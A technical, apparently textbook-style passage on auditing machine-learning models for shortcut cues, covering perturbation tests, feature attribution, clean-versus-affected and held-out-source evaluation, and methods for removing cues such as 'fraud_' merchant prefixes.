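A perturbation test always compares the original with something else, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, show this with TabLLM, an older language model adapted to classify table rows written as text. A common test of whether such a model benefits from column names is to permute them, so that "age" might stand above the incomes. Sheem and colleagues also tried neutral names. The table gives the differences in AUC:

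| Dataset | Correct minus permuted | Correct minus neutral | Neutral minus permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |
| Credit-g | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| Bank | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |

On Credit-g, the model did just as well with neutral names as with correct ones, so the 0.066 drop in AUC from permuting the names came entirely from the harm done by wrong names. On Bank, the model did better with permuted names than with correct ones, but correct names beat neutral ones by 0.089.

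Sheem and colleagues call the first difference "content sensitivity" and the second "predictive utility". They argue that a comparison measures utility only if it removes the tested meaning, preserves everything else in the input, and leaves the model and its training unchanged. Of the 18 published comparisons they found that claimed a benefit from this kind of information, only one clearly met all three conditions. Eleven failed at least one, and the papers on the other six gave too little detail to judge. The information may still have been useful in those 17 cases, but the comparisons did not show that it was.

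Even among neutral names, the choice can change the result. Across 24 sets of generic names, the average benefit over the nine datasets was always positive, but on four datasets the estimate was positive with some sets and negative with others. Only one of those four reversals was clearly more than noise.

Replacing a suspicious prefix such as "fraud_" with "verified_" would show that the model's output depends on the wording, but it would exaggerate the benefit of deleting "fraud_", because "verified_" also influences the output. A better test substitutes several neutral prefixes in turn and reports the range of results.

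### What feature attribution adds

A perturbation test needs a suspect. Feature attribution can supply one by estimating how much each field or word contributes to a model's predictions.

SHAP divides the difference between the model's prediction for one record and its average prediction among the record's fields. If the average fraud score is 5% and a particular payment gets 45%, SHAP might attribute 25 percentage points of the difference to the amount, 10 to the hour and 5 to the merchant. A field's contribution can depend on which other fields the model already has, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the fields could be added. Permutation importance is a simpler method that shuffles one field's values among the records and measures how far the model's performance falls.

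If every merchant name began with "fraud_", neither shuffling the merchants nor SHAP would normally expose the prefix. Every record would still have it after shuffling, and so would the typical records that SHAP uses for comparison. A method that deletes words from individual records, such as LIME, could find it.

Correlated fields cause a more common problem. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a classifier reaches 97% accuracy on breast cancer data, but shuffling any single field lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The drops are small because many of the fields carry nearly the same information, so the model can do without any one of them. For the same reason, a cue can look harmless in this test if another field is a close substitute for it.

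One remedy is to keep only one field from each group of correlated fields, which left the accuracy in this example at 97%. Shuffling or deleting a whole group at once is often better for an audit, because the engineer can then test the original model.

Shuffling can also make correlated fields look too important. If an engineer shuffles the balances in a payment dataset, some customers will appear to pay $5,000 from an account that holds $10. The model wasn't trained on such records, so its errors on them are weak evidence of how it handles real ones. In a simulation in *TRIP* (2025), permutation importance ranked six correlated fields above two independent ones that were more important. Shuffling only among similar records reduces this problem but can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated fields, as *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains.

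SHAP rankings can change when an engineer retrains the same model. Many fraud classifiers use boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how a tree choosing between two nearly identical fields picks one almost arbitrarily, which affects later trees. Either field can therefore rank higher, though the predictions barely change. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that no ranking of correlated fields can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every field in order. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. In an audit, engineers can use these ties to decide which fields to test together.

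An engineer can check an attribution method by planting a cue. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) added artificial tokens that revealed the label to part of a training set. The model trained on this data scored 100% on test examples where a model trained without the tokens did no better than chance, so it was clearly using them. A good attribution method should rank those tokens as most important. A method that passes this test may still miss an unknown cue, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) cautions against relying on explanations to find cues that nobody already suspects.

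### An automated detector and its error rate

Some researchers have tried to automate the search. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, look for cues at a single moment in a series of measurements, such as a heart trace. After training, their software calculates how sensitive the model's error is to a small change at each time point. For each class it averages these gradients over the training examples, takes the absolute value, and finds the largest point's share of the total:

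score(class) = max δₜ / Σ δₜ

Here δₜ is the absolute average gradient at time t. A score above 0.15 means one moment dominates, and the software reports a shortcut.

To test the detector, Ibarra and colleagues added a spike to the start of every training example in one class and left the test data unchanged. On one dataset of hand movements, this lowered the model's test accuracy from 90% to 49%. The spike clearly affected the model on 24 of 40 datasets, and they evaluated the detector on those 24. The detector found the affected class in 19 of them, or 79%. It also wrongly flagged the other class in four. On the 24 unmodified datasets, it flagged no class.

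These figures are encouraging but imprecise. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, a run of 24 datasets without an alarm would occur about one time in 12. The highest score on unmodified data was 0.146, just under the threshold, and it came from a dataset with only 24 time points. Short series have higher scores because even equal gradients would give each of 24 points a share of 0.042, compared with 0.001 for 900 points. A fixed threshold may therefore not suit every dataset. The planted cue was also about as easy to find as possible, because it occupied the same position in every example of one class.

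### A cue can be detectable without being used

Ibarra and colleagues' spike marked one class perfectly, but it had no clear effect on the models for 16 of the 40 datasets. A model may not use a cue if other patterns are easier to learn, if the cue is too weak to help much, or if training ends too soon. A language model can also rely on a prefix that no screen of the data would detect.

In an audit of data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), Xin tested both whether cues could be detected and whether a model used them. In RLVR, a language model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check. The software rewards correct answers and adjusts the model to produce more like them. If a cue helps the model pick correct answers, the reward can reinforce using the cue as well as the intended reasoning.

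The data were the multiple-choice questions with human-written right answers and machine-written wrong ones. Xin's screening classifier could tell the two apart slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.562), so a model might learn to pick whichever option looked most human.

To find out whether one did, Xin used a language model to paraphrase every option in a second copy of the data, so that right and wrong answers had a similar style. For code, the paraphrasing model changed only names, comments and formatting, because a full rewrite might have repaired the errors that made the wrong answers wrong. Xin then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 questions each, one with the original options and one with the paraphrased ones. Both took the same 900 test questions in three versions:

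| Training data | Original options | All options paraphrased | One wrong option restored | Drop between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 2.1 points |
| Paraphrased | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 2.7 points |

Xin expected a model that had learned the cue to favour the restored option. The model trained on the original data should then have shown the larger drop, but its drop was slightly smaller. Xin concluded that the model had not used a detectable artefact under this training budget, and acknowledged that longer training might give a different result.

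The test was too small to support much more than that. If the four scores in the last two versions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the drops would run from about −6 to +5 points. Using each model's paired answers would probably narrow it, but Xin reports only the totals. The interval leaves out variation between training runs, because Xin trained each model only once.

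Even if a model relied fully on the cue, the effect might have been too small to detect. With an AUC of 0.562, a model that always chose the most human-looking of four options would be right about 31% of the time instead of 25%, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. If only one wrong option had the cue and the model otherwise guessed, its accuracy would fall by about two percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 14,000 questions under the same assumptions. A language model might pick up more from the wording than Xin's five statistics did, which would make the effect larger and easier to detect.

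Another problem is that the restored option was not human text, because a language model had written all the wrong options in the original data. Learning to pick human writing would therefore not clearly make a model more likely to choose the restored option, and might even make it less likely to.

Comparing the first two versions avoids this problem, because paraphrasing removes the human wording from the right answers. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points for the model trained on the original data and by 6.6 points for the other model. The difference is again close to zero, but its margin of error is almost six points, about as much as a model would gain by using the cue fully.

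Both models also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing after only 60 training steps. They had learned little about the task, so their failure to learn a weak cue is little evidence of whether a model trained for longer would learn it. Xin's result is evidence against a large, quickly learned effect, but the data may still contain a usable shortcut.

If a perturbation test flips none of 50 predictions, the true flip rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. With 300 unchanged predictions, the upper limit falls to 1%. Before the test, an engineer should decide the smallest flip rate that would matter and choose a sample large enough to detect it. For a bank that processes a million legitimate payments a day, a 1% flip rate towards "fraud" would mean 10,000 extra false alarms a day.

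## Comparing scores on clean, affected and unfamiliar data

A perturbation test shows whether a model uses a cue, but anyone relying on a reported score also needs to know how much the cue inflates it. If evaluators can tell which test cases contain the cue, they can score those cases separately. If they can't, but the data came from several sources, they can test the model on a source left out of training.

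### Clean and affected subsets

The evaluator marks each test case as affected if it contains the cue and as clean if it doesn't. Suppose the support-email classifier gets 92% of 400 affected emails right and 77% of 600 clean ones, which makes 83% overall. If the affected emails would have scored like the clean ones without the cue, the cue has inflated accuracy by six percentage points:

inflation = share of affected cases × gap = 0.4 × (92 − 77) = 6

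This formula works for accuracy but not for F1, which isn't a simple average over cases.

Scores on the two subsets can also differ when the model ignores the cue, for example because the subsets have different class balances. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate transactions, with or without the cue. Its F1 is 0.74 on an affected subset with 500 frauds among 1,000 transactions, but 0.61 on a clean subset with 50 frauds among 1,000.

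A simple check is to compare a subset's score with the score its mix of classes would predict. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) did this for a classifier that sorts photographs of data-centre hardware, to find out whether it did better on images from websites that had supplied many of its training images. Familiarity with a website did not seem to help. Accuracy was 62.0% for the most familiar websites and 60.3% for the least familiar, but the mix of classes predicted a larger gap, 66.1% against 60.7%.

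Affected cases may also be easier for legitimate reasons. Suppose 80% of the affected emails report outages and 20% ask about bills, while the proportions are reversed among the clean emails. Among clean emails, the classifier gets 95% of outage reports and 72.5% of billing questions right. Reweighting gives the clean emails the same mix as the affected ones:

reweighted clean accuracy = 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 72.5 = 90.5%

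The gap shrinks from 15 points to 1.5, and the estimated inflation from 6 points to 0.6. Matching has the same aim, but the evaluator selects clean and affected cases that are alike in other respects, rather than changing the weights.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) develops a general version of reweighting for comparing groups of people. It shows that even the best possible model will usually score differently on groups whose data differ, so a gap alone doesn't show that something is wrong. It also warns that the adjustment can hide a real fault. If the classifier does badly on billing questions because its training data had too few of them, reweighting by topic makes that failure look like an ordinary difference between the subsets. An evaluator should avoid adjusting for anything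 the cue reveals, such as the telephone system an email came through, because that would remove the effect they want to measure.

A study of hip X-rays shows how much matching can change a result. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model to detect fractures and tested it on the same 207 X-rays with fractures each time, but with different sets of X-rays without fractures:

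| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on hospital variables too, such as the scanner and the order's priority | 0.52 |

The last score is indistinguishable from chance, so the model was mostly relying on patient characteristics and hospital procedures associated with fractures. But when Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching for another team's fracture detector, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on.

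All these test sets contained about 50% fractures, compared with 3% in the original data. An evaluator who compares average precision instead of AUC before and after matching has to keep the base rate the same.

### The employment tribunal judgments

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) used clean and affected subsets to study programs that predict the outcomes of court cases. Such a program would be useful to someone deciding whether to sue, but researchers usually have to train it on published judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. The dataset contained 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal. The input for each claim was a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words long. Language models wrote both from the judgment.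 The prompt for the summaries was designed to keep outcomes out, but some still appeared.

The models had to predict whether the claimant won, lost, or got some other result, such as a postponement. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims. A human expert read the full judgments to label the 1,128 test claims, none of which came from a case in the training set.

Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law then read the same short texts as the models, predicted each outcome and marked whether the text revealed it. Watson and colleagues counted a claim as leaky if at least one student had marked its text as revealing the outcome, which gave 289 leaky claims (25.6%).

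They describe this subset as containing both explicit leakage, such as a statement that a claim "succeeds", and implicit leakage, such as a remark that a party "failed to establish" something. But the students' written instructions asked only whether the text revealed the outcome explicitly, so the clean subset probably still contains implicit cues, which would make the gap too small. The students may also have been more willing to mark leakage when the outcome seemed obvious for other reasons, which could make the gap too large.

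The main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. The best model reached 62.3 out of 100, compared with about 51 for the law students. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on leaky claims than on clean ones. Watson and colleagues show the gaps in a chart and give a figure for only one, −0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model that counts single words. They describe the other gaps as substantial but don't give confidence intervals or adjust for the mix of outcomes or types of claim.

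The exception was the single-word model, whose gap was near zero. Watson and colleagues argue that single words can't express most of the leakage. For example, "dismissed" may refer to the claim or to the employee. If the leaky claims were simply easier, the single-word model should have done better on them too. Its result therefore suggests that the other models were using the cues, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model and has no confidence interval.

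To find the cues themselves, Watson and colleagues gave DeepSeek, a language model, the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best classifier counts. They did not include the outcomes or the classifier's weights for the phrases. DeepSeek flagged 200 phrases (4%) as explicit or implicit leakage, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The flagged phrases were more likely than the others to have very large weights.

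A law professor and a law PhD candidate judged whether each of 30 phrases was leakage, without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. These figures are low for a yes-or-no question. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 phrases, so a reviewer who called every phrase leakage would also have agreed with it on 67%.

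Watson and colleagues reply that their experiments need a list that covers most of the strong cues, even if it also includes some harmless phrases. But including harmless phrases affects how the results can be interpreted. For example, they list "unauthorised deduction from" as a leaky phrase that pointed to a win, but it looks like part of the name of a common type of claim, which a claimant knows before the hearing. If such claims often succeed, the phrase is legitimate evidence.

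They then tested the three-word model with and without the flagged phrases:

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.27 |
| Same model, flagged phrases removed from the test claims | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Model trained on only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |

A classifier using only the 200 phrases scored higher than the law students. A program that always predicted a loss would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. Yet retraining without the phrases lowered the score by only 0.65 points. If accuracy fell by the same amount, that would mean about seven more errors in the 1,128 claims, which could easily be chance.

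Watson and colleagues conclude that models use the cues when they are available but still find useful information without them. That is plausible, but the loss may also be small because other wording in the summaries reveals the same outcomes. A judge can reject a claim in many different words, and DeepSeek could flag only phrases that it recognised. Scoring the retrained model separately on clean and leaky claims would help to distinguish these explanations, because a persistent gap between the scores would suggest that cues remained.

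The most direct test would use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when researchers used such documents. They point out that the earlier documents may also have lacked legitimate information, so the drop may overstate the effect of leakage.

### When a source stands in for the label

Marking cases as clean or affected requires a known cue. Often an evaluator knows only that the dataset combines several collections, as in this invented set of emails:

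| Source | Scam | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of reported scams | 1,000 | 0 |
| A company's mailbox | 0 | 1,000 |
| Help-desk queries | 500 | 500 |

A classifier that recognises only the source can label everything from the archive a scam and everything from the mailbox ordinary. Even if it labels the help-desk queries at random, it gets 2,500 of the 3,000 emails right, or 83%, and it will score about the same on a random test split. In leave-one-source-out testing, the engineer trains on the archive and the mailbox and tests on the help-desk queries, where this classifier would be right only half the time. The engineer then repeats this with each other source held out.

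Real collections have the same problem. In a public set of brain scans, the scans with and without tumours came from different sources. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that a classifier could separate the two groups with 95.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) using only the technical information in the files' headers.

Plain text can reveal its source too. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) found that classifiers given only the user's messages from a chatbot conversation could identify which of two collections it came from with 63% to 87% accuracy. A classifier can use the source as a shortcut only if the sources differ in their mix of labels, so a table like the one above is the first thing to ask for.

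Scores on clean and affected data can't always be compared. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the training and test sets of 128 well-known time-series datasets. In 41 of them, the two sets shared a source or contained identical series. For another 65, there was too little information to tell whether they did.

### Malicious prompts: ordinary and held-out scores

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied leave-one-source-out testing to classifiers that detect malicious prompts sent to language models. About 105,000 prompts came from 18 public datasets, and 47% of them were malicious. Fomin merged two similar datasets for testing, which left 17 sources. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often infer the label by recognising the source. A separate classifier trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time.

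The detectors were simple linear classifiers that used a language model's internal activity as input. Fomin built them on four language models and compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the sources, with held-out sources:

| Language model | AUC, sources mixed | AUC, source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
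| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the first model, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This problem did not show on an ordinary test set, where the AUC was 0.997. The loss also varied between sources. For the six sources with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 percentage points higher on those sets than when Fomin held out the whole source.

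Part of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores across classifiers rather than from worse ranking of prompts within a source. Fomin pooled the scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 may mean different things for different classifiers. The best threshold for raising an alarm ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the source. But accuracy also fell on individual sources, so pooling can't explain the whole fall.

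A held-out source may also contain kinds of malicious prompt that the others lack. An evaluator should therefore not report the whole fall in score as inflation from a cue, because part of it may come from the difficulty of the new material. However, 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another source. These copies stay in the training data when the engineer holds out one source, so the held-out score may still be slightly too high.

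To look for features that fail to carry over, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each source:

retention = the smallest value of (weight without source i) / (weight with all sources)

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all sources, 1.9 without source A and 0.3 without source B, its retention is 0.15 (0.3 / 2.0), because most of its weight depends on source B. Fomin treated retention below 0.5 as a sign of a shortcut and flagged 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama-3.1-8B. A threshold of 0.3 would have flagged 7, and a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged 28.

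Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is illegitimate, because a feature that detects a genuine threat found in only one source would also lose its weight. Removing all 14 flagged features changed the average AUC on mixed sources only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts caused the fall in scores. Retention is useful for deciding which features to inspect, but it doesn't estimate how much they inflate a score.

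Scores drop much less on other datasets. In *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026), a scam-email classifier had an average AUC of 0.71 on held-out sources, compared with 0.73 on a random split. However, at the default threshold it caught only 29% of the emails in one source that consisted entirely of scams. The classifier could still rank emails from unfamiliar sources about as well as those from familiar ones, but a company would have had to choose a new threshold to use it.

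### When the base rate changes with the source

Holding out a source usually also changes the base rate, which can make the drop in score look larger than it is. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from Reuters and all the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier given only each article's subject field scored an F1 of 1.000, because no subject occurred in both classes.

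Verma dropped that field from the inputs, deleted the agency's name and removed duplicates. The best simple classifier still had an F1 of 0.991 on a random split. Verma then trained it on some subjects and tested it on others. F1 fell to 0.807, but the share of fake articles had also fallen, from 46% to 12%. When Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original share, F1 was 0.943. Most of the drop therefore came from the change in the share of fake articles.

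Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Verma treats this fall as the true loss of ability, but it is probably exaggerated too, because average precision also depends on the base rate. AUC does not depend on the base rate, and it fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872.

Splitting the data by date barely lowered the scores, because the publishers' styles stayed the same over time. An evaluator therefore needs to hold out whatever the cue depends on, here the publishers. Testing on a later period is not enough if the data come from the same sources.

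A larger language model, DistilBERT, did better than the simple classifier on the random split but much worse on new subjects. Its F1 fell from 0.9995 on validation articles from familiar subjects to 0.26 on articles from new ones. Verma also tested three models on an independent set of short political statements. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". The statements averaged 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the change of format may explain some of the poor performance.

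### Encrypted network traffic

The same comparisons apply to data that isn't text. Wang and colleagues studied classifiers that identify the application or malware behind encrypted network traffic. Because the content is encrypted, these classifiers rely on technical fields in each packet. Wang and colleagues ranked the fields by adjusted mutual information with the label and sorted the suspicious ones into three groups. Network addresses, ports and server names can identify the label directly. Timestamps and sequence numbers start from values particular to one connection, so a model can learn to recognise the connection. Fields such as the window size, which controls how much data a computer will accept at once, depend on network conditions.

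They then blanked groups of fields and measured accuracy on six datasets. These are the results for NetMamba, a model pretrained on network traffic:

| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports blanked | Server names blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 94.7% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| SurfsharkVPN | 96.2% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
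| USTC-TFC2016 | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Ransomware | 39.1% | 28.7% | 37.9% |

Blanking the addresses and ports lowered accuracy on every dataset, and it did the same for a decision tree. Removing server names raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets in Wang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it consistently lowered accuracy.

These tests used ordinary splits within each dataset, so they show that the models benefited from addresses and ports there, but not how the models would do on a new network. CrossNet2021 would have allowed a direct test, because it contains traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow, unreliable one. Wang and colleagues found that window size varied far more between the two networks than packet length did. Training on one network's traffic and testing on the other's would have shown how much that variation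 affects accuracy.

### What an evaluator should publish

The most useful report gives scores with and without the cue, separates the scores for clean and affected cases, and compares them with a trivial baseline at the natural base rate. In an invented example, a bank expects 5,000 frauds among a million transactions, and the cue appears in half the frauds and a tenth of the legitimate transactions.

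| | Frauds caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, all transactions | 4,000 of 5,000 | 9,950 | 80% | 29% |
| Affected transactions only | 2,375 of 2,500 | 3,980 | 95% | 37% |
| Clean transactions only | 1,625 of 2,500 | 5,970 | 65% | 21% |
| Retrained without the cue, all transactions | 3,400 of 5,000 | 9,950 | 68% | 25% |
| Flag every payment over $1,000 | 2,000 of 5,000 | 19,900 | 40% | 9% |
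| Flag everything | 5,000 of 5,000 | 995,000 | 100% | 0.5% |

The retrained classifier catches 600 fewer frauds with the same number of false alarms, but it is still much better than a rule based on the amount. If the test sample is balanced, like the one Shuster and colleagues used, the evaluator can convert its precision to the natural base rate:

precision = recall × base rate / [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

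The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate transactions that the classifier flags. The conversion is accurate only if this rate and recall are the same in deployment, so the bank still needs to check both on its own recent transactions.

The report should also state the number of cases and the mix of labels in each subset, and give a confidence interval for each gap. For data from several sources, it should list each held-out score beside that source's mix of labels. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests detectors of harmful add-ons for AI agents, does not average its held-out scores because the mixes differ so much. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.73 across four sources. AUC can't be calculated for a source with only one label, so the evaluator should report recall if all the cases are positive and the false-alarm rate if all are negative.

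## Removing or neutralising a cue

Once an audit finds a shortcut cue that affects a model's predictions, an engineer can change the records, the mix of training cases or the model itself. The choice depends on whether the cue is statistical, semantic or both.

| Method | Effect on a statistical cue | Effect on a semantic cue |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the field | Removes it, unless a proxy remains | Removes it |
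| Delete a string | Removes it, unless the deletion leaves a trace | Removes it |
| Replace with one placeholder | Removes it | Removes it |
| Replace with consistent codes | None | Removes it |
| Rewrite the text | May weaken it | May weaken it |
| Drop or reweight training cases | Weakens it | None if the model isn't trained on them |
| Add counterexamples | Weakens it | Weakens it if the model sees the examples |
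| Erase it from the model's representation | Hides it from linear classifiers | Hides it from linear classifiers |

### Dropping the field

The simplest method is to delete the whole field, which suits a field with no legitimate use, such as an investigator's closing note. If a language model will read the record, the field's name has to be deleted as well as its value.

Dropping a field fails to remove a cue when the other fields contain a proxy for it, as with PaySim's balance discrepancy. It can also remove useful signal. Dropping Sparkov's merchant field would remove the "fraud_" prefix, but also the record of where each cardholder shops.

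### Deleting a string: the merchant names

If only part of a field is a cue, the engineer can delete that part, as Shuster and colleagues did with Sparkov's merchant names. One rule is to delete "fraud" wherever it occurs, and another is to delete only a leading "fraud_". The table shows the results of case-insensitive versions of both rules on a Sparkov name and four invented ones.

| Original name | Delete "fraud" anywhere | Strip a leading "fraud_" |
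|---|---|---|
| fraud_Herzog Ltd | _Herzog Ltd | Herzog Ltd |
| FRAUD_Kiehn Inc | _Kiehn Inc | Kiehn Inc |
| fraudulent_Lockman Ltd | ulent_Lockman Ltd | fraudulent_Lockman Ltd |
| fraud_Fraud Prevention Services Ltd | _ Prevention Services Ltd | Fraud Prevention Services Ltd |
| fraud_Prevention Services Ltd | _Prevention Services Ltd | Prevention Services Ltd |

Deleting "fraud" from a name like "fraud_Kiehn Inc" leaves an underscore. This is harmless if every name had the prefix, but if only some did, the underscore marks exactly those names, and a classifier can use it just as it would have used the word. Deleting "fraud" from "fraudulent" leaves "ulent", which creates the same problem. A case-sensitive rule that deletes "fraud" would also miss "FRAUD_Kiehn Inc".

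Stripping the prefix avoids these traces but leaves "fraudulent_Lockman Ltd" unchanged. The engineer has to check whether "fraudulent_" is a second prefix and, if so, add a rule for it.

Fraud Prevention Services Ltd is a genuine business in this example, so its name should stay in the data. The name may still bias a language model towards "fraud", but a bank would encounter such companies in deployment too. A perturbation test on that company's transactions would show whether the name needs further treatment.

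Deleting the word everywhere also gives two companies the same name, "Prevention Services Ltd", once the engineer tidies up the spaces and underscores. A model might then treat a cardholder's first purchase at one company as a repeat visit to the other. Sparkov already has a similar problem with city names. *Unsupervised Quantum Anomaly Detection on Noisy Quantum Processors* (2024) reports inconsistencies after grouping cardholders by city, apparently because cities in different states share a name, and uses zip codes instead. To keep merchants distinct, the engineer can assign each original name an identifier before cleaning.

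Stripping the "fraud_" prefix can also merge names, for example if the data contain both "fraud_Herzog Ltd" and "Herzog Ltd". Merging them is correct only if both names refer to the same merchant, which someone has to check, perhaps by comparing the spending categories under each name.

This pseudocode strips the prefix and runs the main checks:

```
function clean(name):
    if lowercase(name) starts with "fraud_":
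        name = name without its first 6 characters
    return name without spaces at either end

for each part in (training, validation, test):
    cleaned = copy of part, with clean() applied to merchant

    stop if the number of rows has changed
    stop if the number of frauds has changed
    stop if any other column has changed
    stop if any merchant name is now empty

    report the number of unique names before and after
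    report original names that now share a cleaned name
    report names that still contain "fraud", ignoring case
```

For Sparkov, the engineer can compare the row and fraud counts with published ones. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* splits the data by date into 972,506 training, 324,169 validation and 555,719 test transactions, with 5,523, 1,983 and 2,145 frauds respectively. Cleaning the names should leave all six numbers unchanged. If the row count rises, the code may have joined merchants to another table by name after cleaning made two names identical. If it falls, the code may have dropped rows that now look like duplicates.

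The checks need to be read together. For the five names in the table, stripping the prefix leaves five unique names, but two still contain "fraud". Deleting the word and tidying up removes every match but merges two companies, leaving four unique names. An engineer who checked only for remaining matches would choose the deletion. Sparkov has about 800 merchants, so someone can read the full list of names before and after.

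Cleaning can introduce a new cue, so it is also important to read complete records. The file *fraud detection fraud* contains Sparkov frauds converted to short text records. Three of its first four records lack a line break between the merchant's name and the amount, and all three names contain commas. If commas were handled differently when the legitimate transactions were converted, the missing line break would be a statistical cue.

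### Placeholders and consistent codes

Replacing every merchant's name with the same placeholder, such as "[merchant]", removes both the name's meaning and the merchant's identity. A consistent code such as "merchant_417" removes only the meaning, so a classifier can still learn that fraud is more common at one merchant than at another. Codes therefore suit a semantic cue in a field whose identity is useful, but they don't remove a statistical cue. If an engineer replaced "Sent via HL2" with "footer_3" in every support email, a newly trained classifier would learn the same association.

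*Identifying Banking Transaction Descriptions via Support Vector Machine Short-Text Classification* (García-Méndez, Fernández-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sorted Spanish bank transactions into categories for a budgeting app. The software looked for words on lists of first names and surnames and replaced each name with its own tag, which was the same wherever the name appeared. For example, "Supermercado Elvira" became "supermercado #PNegi#". Elvira is a supermarket here, so the software also hid the name of a business. The classifier could still learn that the tag goes with groceries.

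The engineer should assign codes at random. If a file lists all the frauds first, numbering merchants in order of appearance would give low numbers to merchants with fraud. There must also be enough possible codes to make duplicates unlikely. Random three-letter codes for 800 merchants would give about 18 pairs of merchants the same code. The engineer has to save the table of codes for deployment and decide in advance how to treat new merchants.

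Codes also hide legitimate clues, such as what a shop sells, from a language model. Shuster and colleagues accept that an engineer can mask some personal details, such as names, but argue that obscuring most fields would make a fraud investigation less useful.

### Rewriting text

Sometimes a cue lies in the style of a text rather than in any one word or phrase, as in the agent logs that Xu and Gao studied. An engineer can then have a person or a language model rewrite every text in a uniform style.

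The person or model rewriting the texts should not know the labels and should follow the same instructions for both classes. If a model rewrites only the urgent emails, its style becomes a new cue for urgency. Rewriting can also change the evidence for the label. "Payments down since 9, call me NOW" might become "The payment system has been unavailable since 9:00. Please call", which sounds less urgent. To catch such changes, someone can label a sample of the rewritten texts without seeing the originals and compare the results with the existing labels.

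### Changing the mix of training cases

An engineer can also break the link between a statistical cue and the label without editing any text, by dropping cases or weighting them differently in training. The table shows both options for the archive of 1,000 support emails.

| | Emails | Kept after dropping | Weight instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with "Sent via HL2" | 450 | 50 | 0.56 |
| Urgent, without it | 50 | 50 | 5 |
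| Routine, with it | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Routine, without it | 450 | 50 | 0.56 |

Dropping cases leaves only 200 emails. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 and gives each one the weight

weight = P(cue) × P(label) / P(cue and label)

Each row of the table then has a total weight of 250, so the line no longer predicts the label. But the classifier now depends heavily on the 100 emails with a weight of 5, and a labelling mistake in one of them would count nine times as much as a mistake elsewhere. A common measure of effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 360. If every urgent email had the line, neither method could work, because there would be no urgent emails without it to keep or weight.

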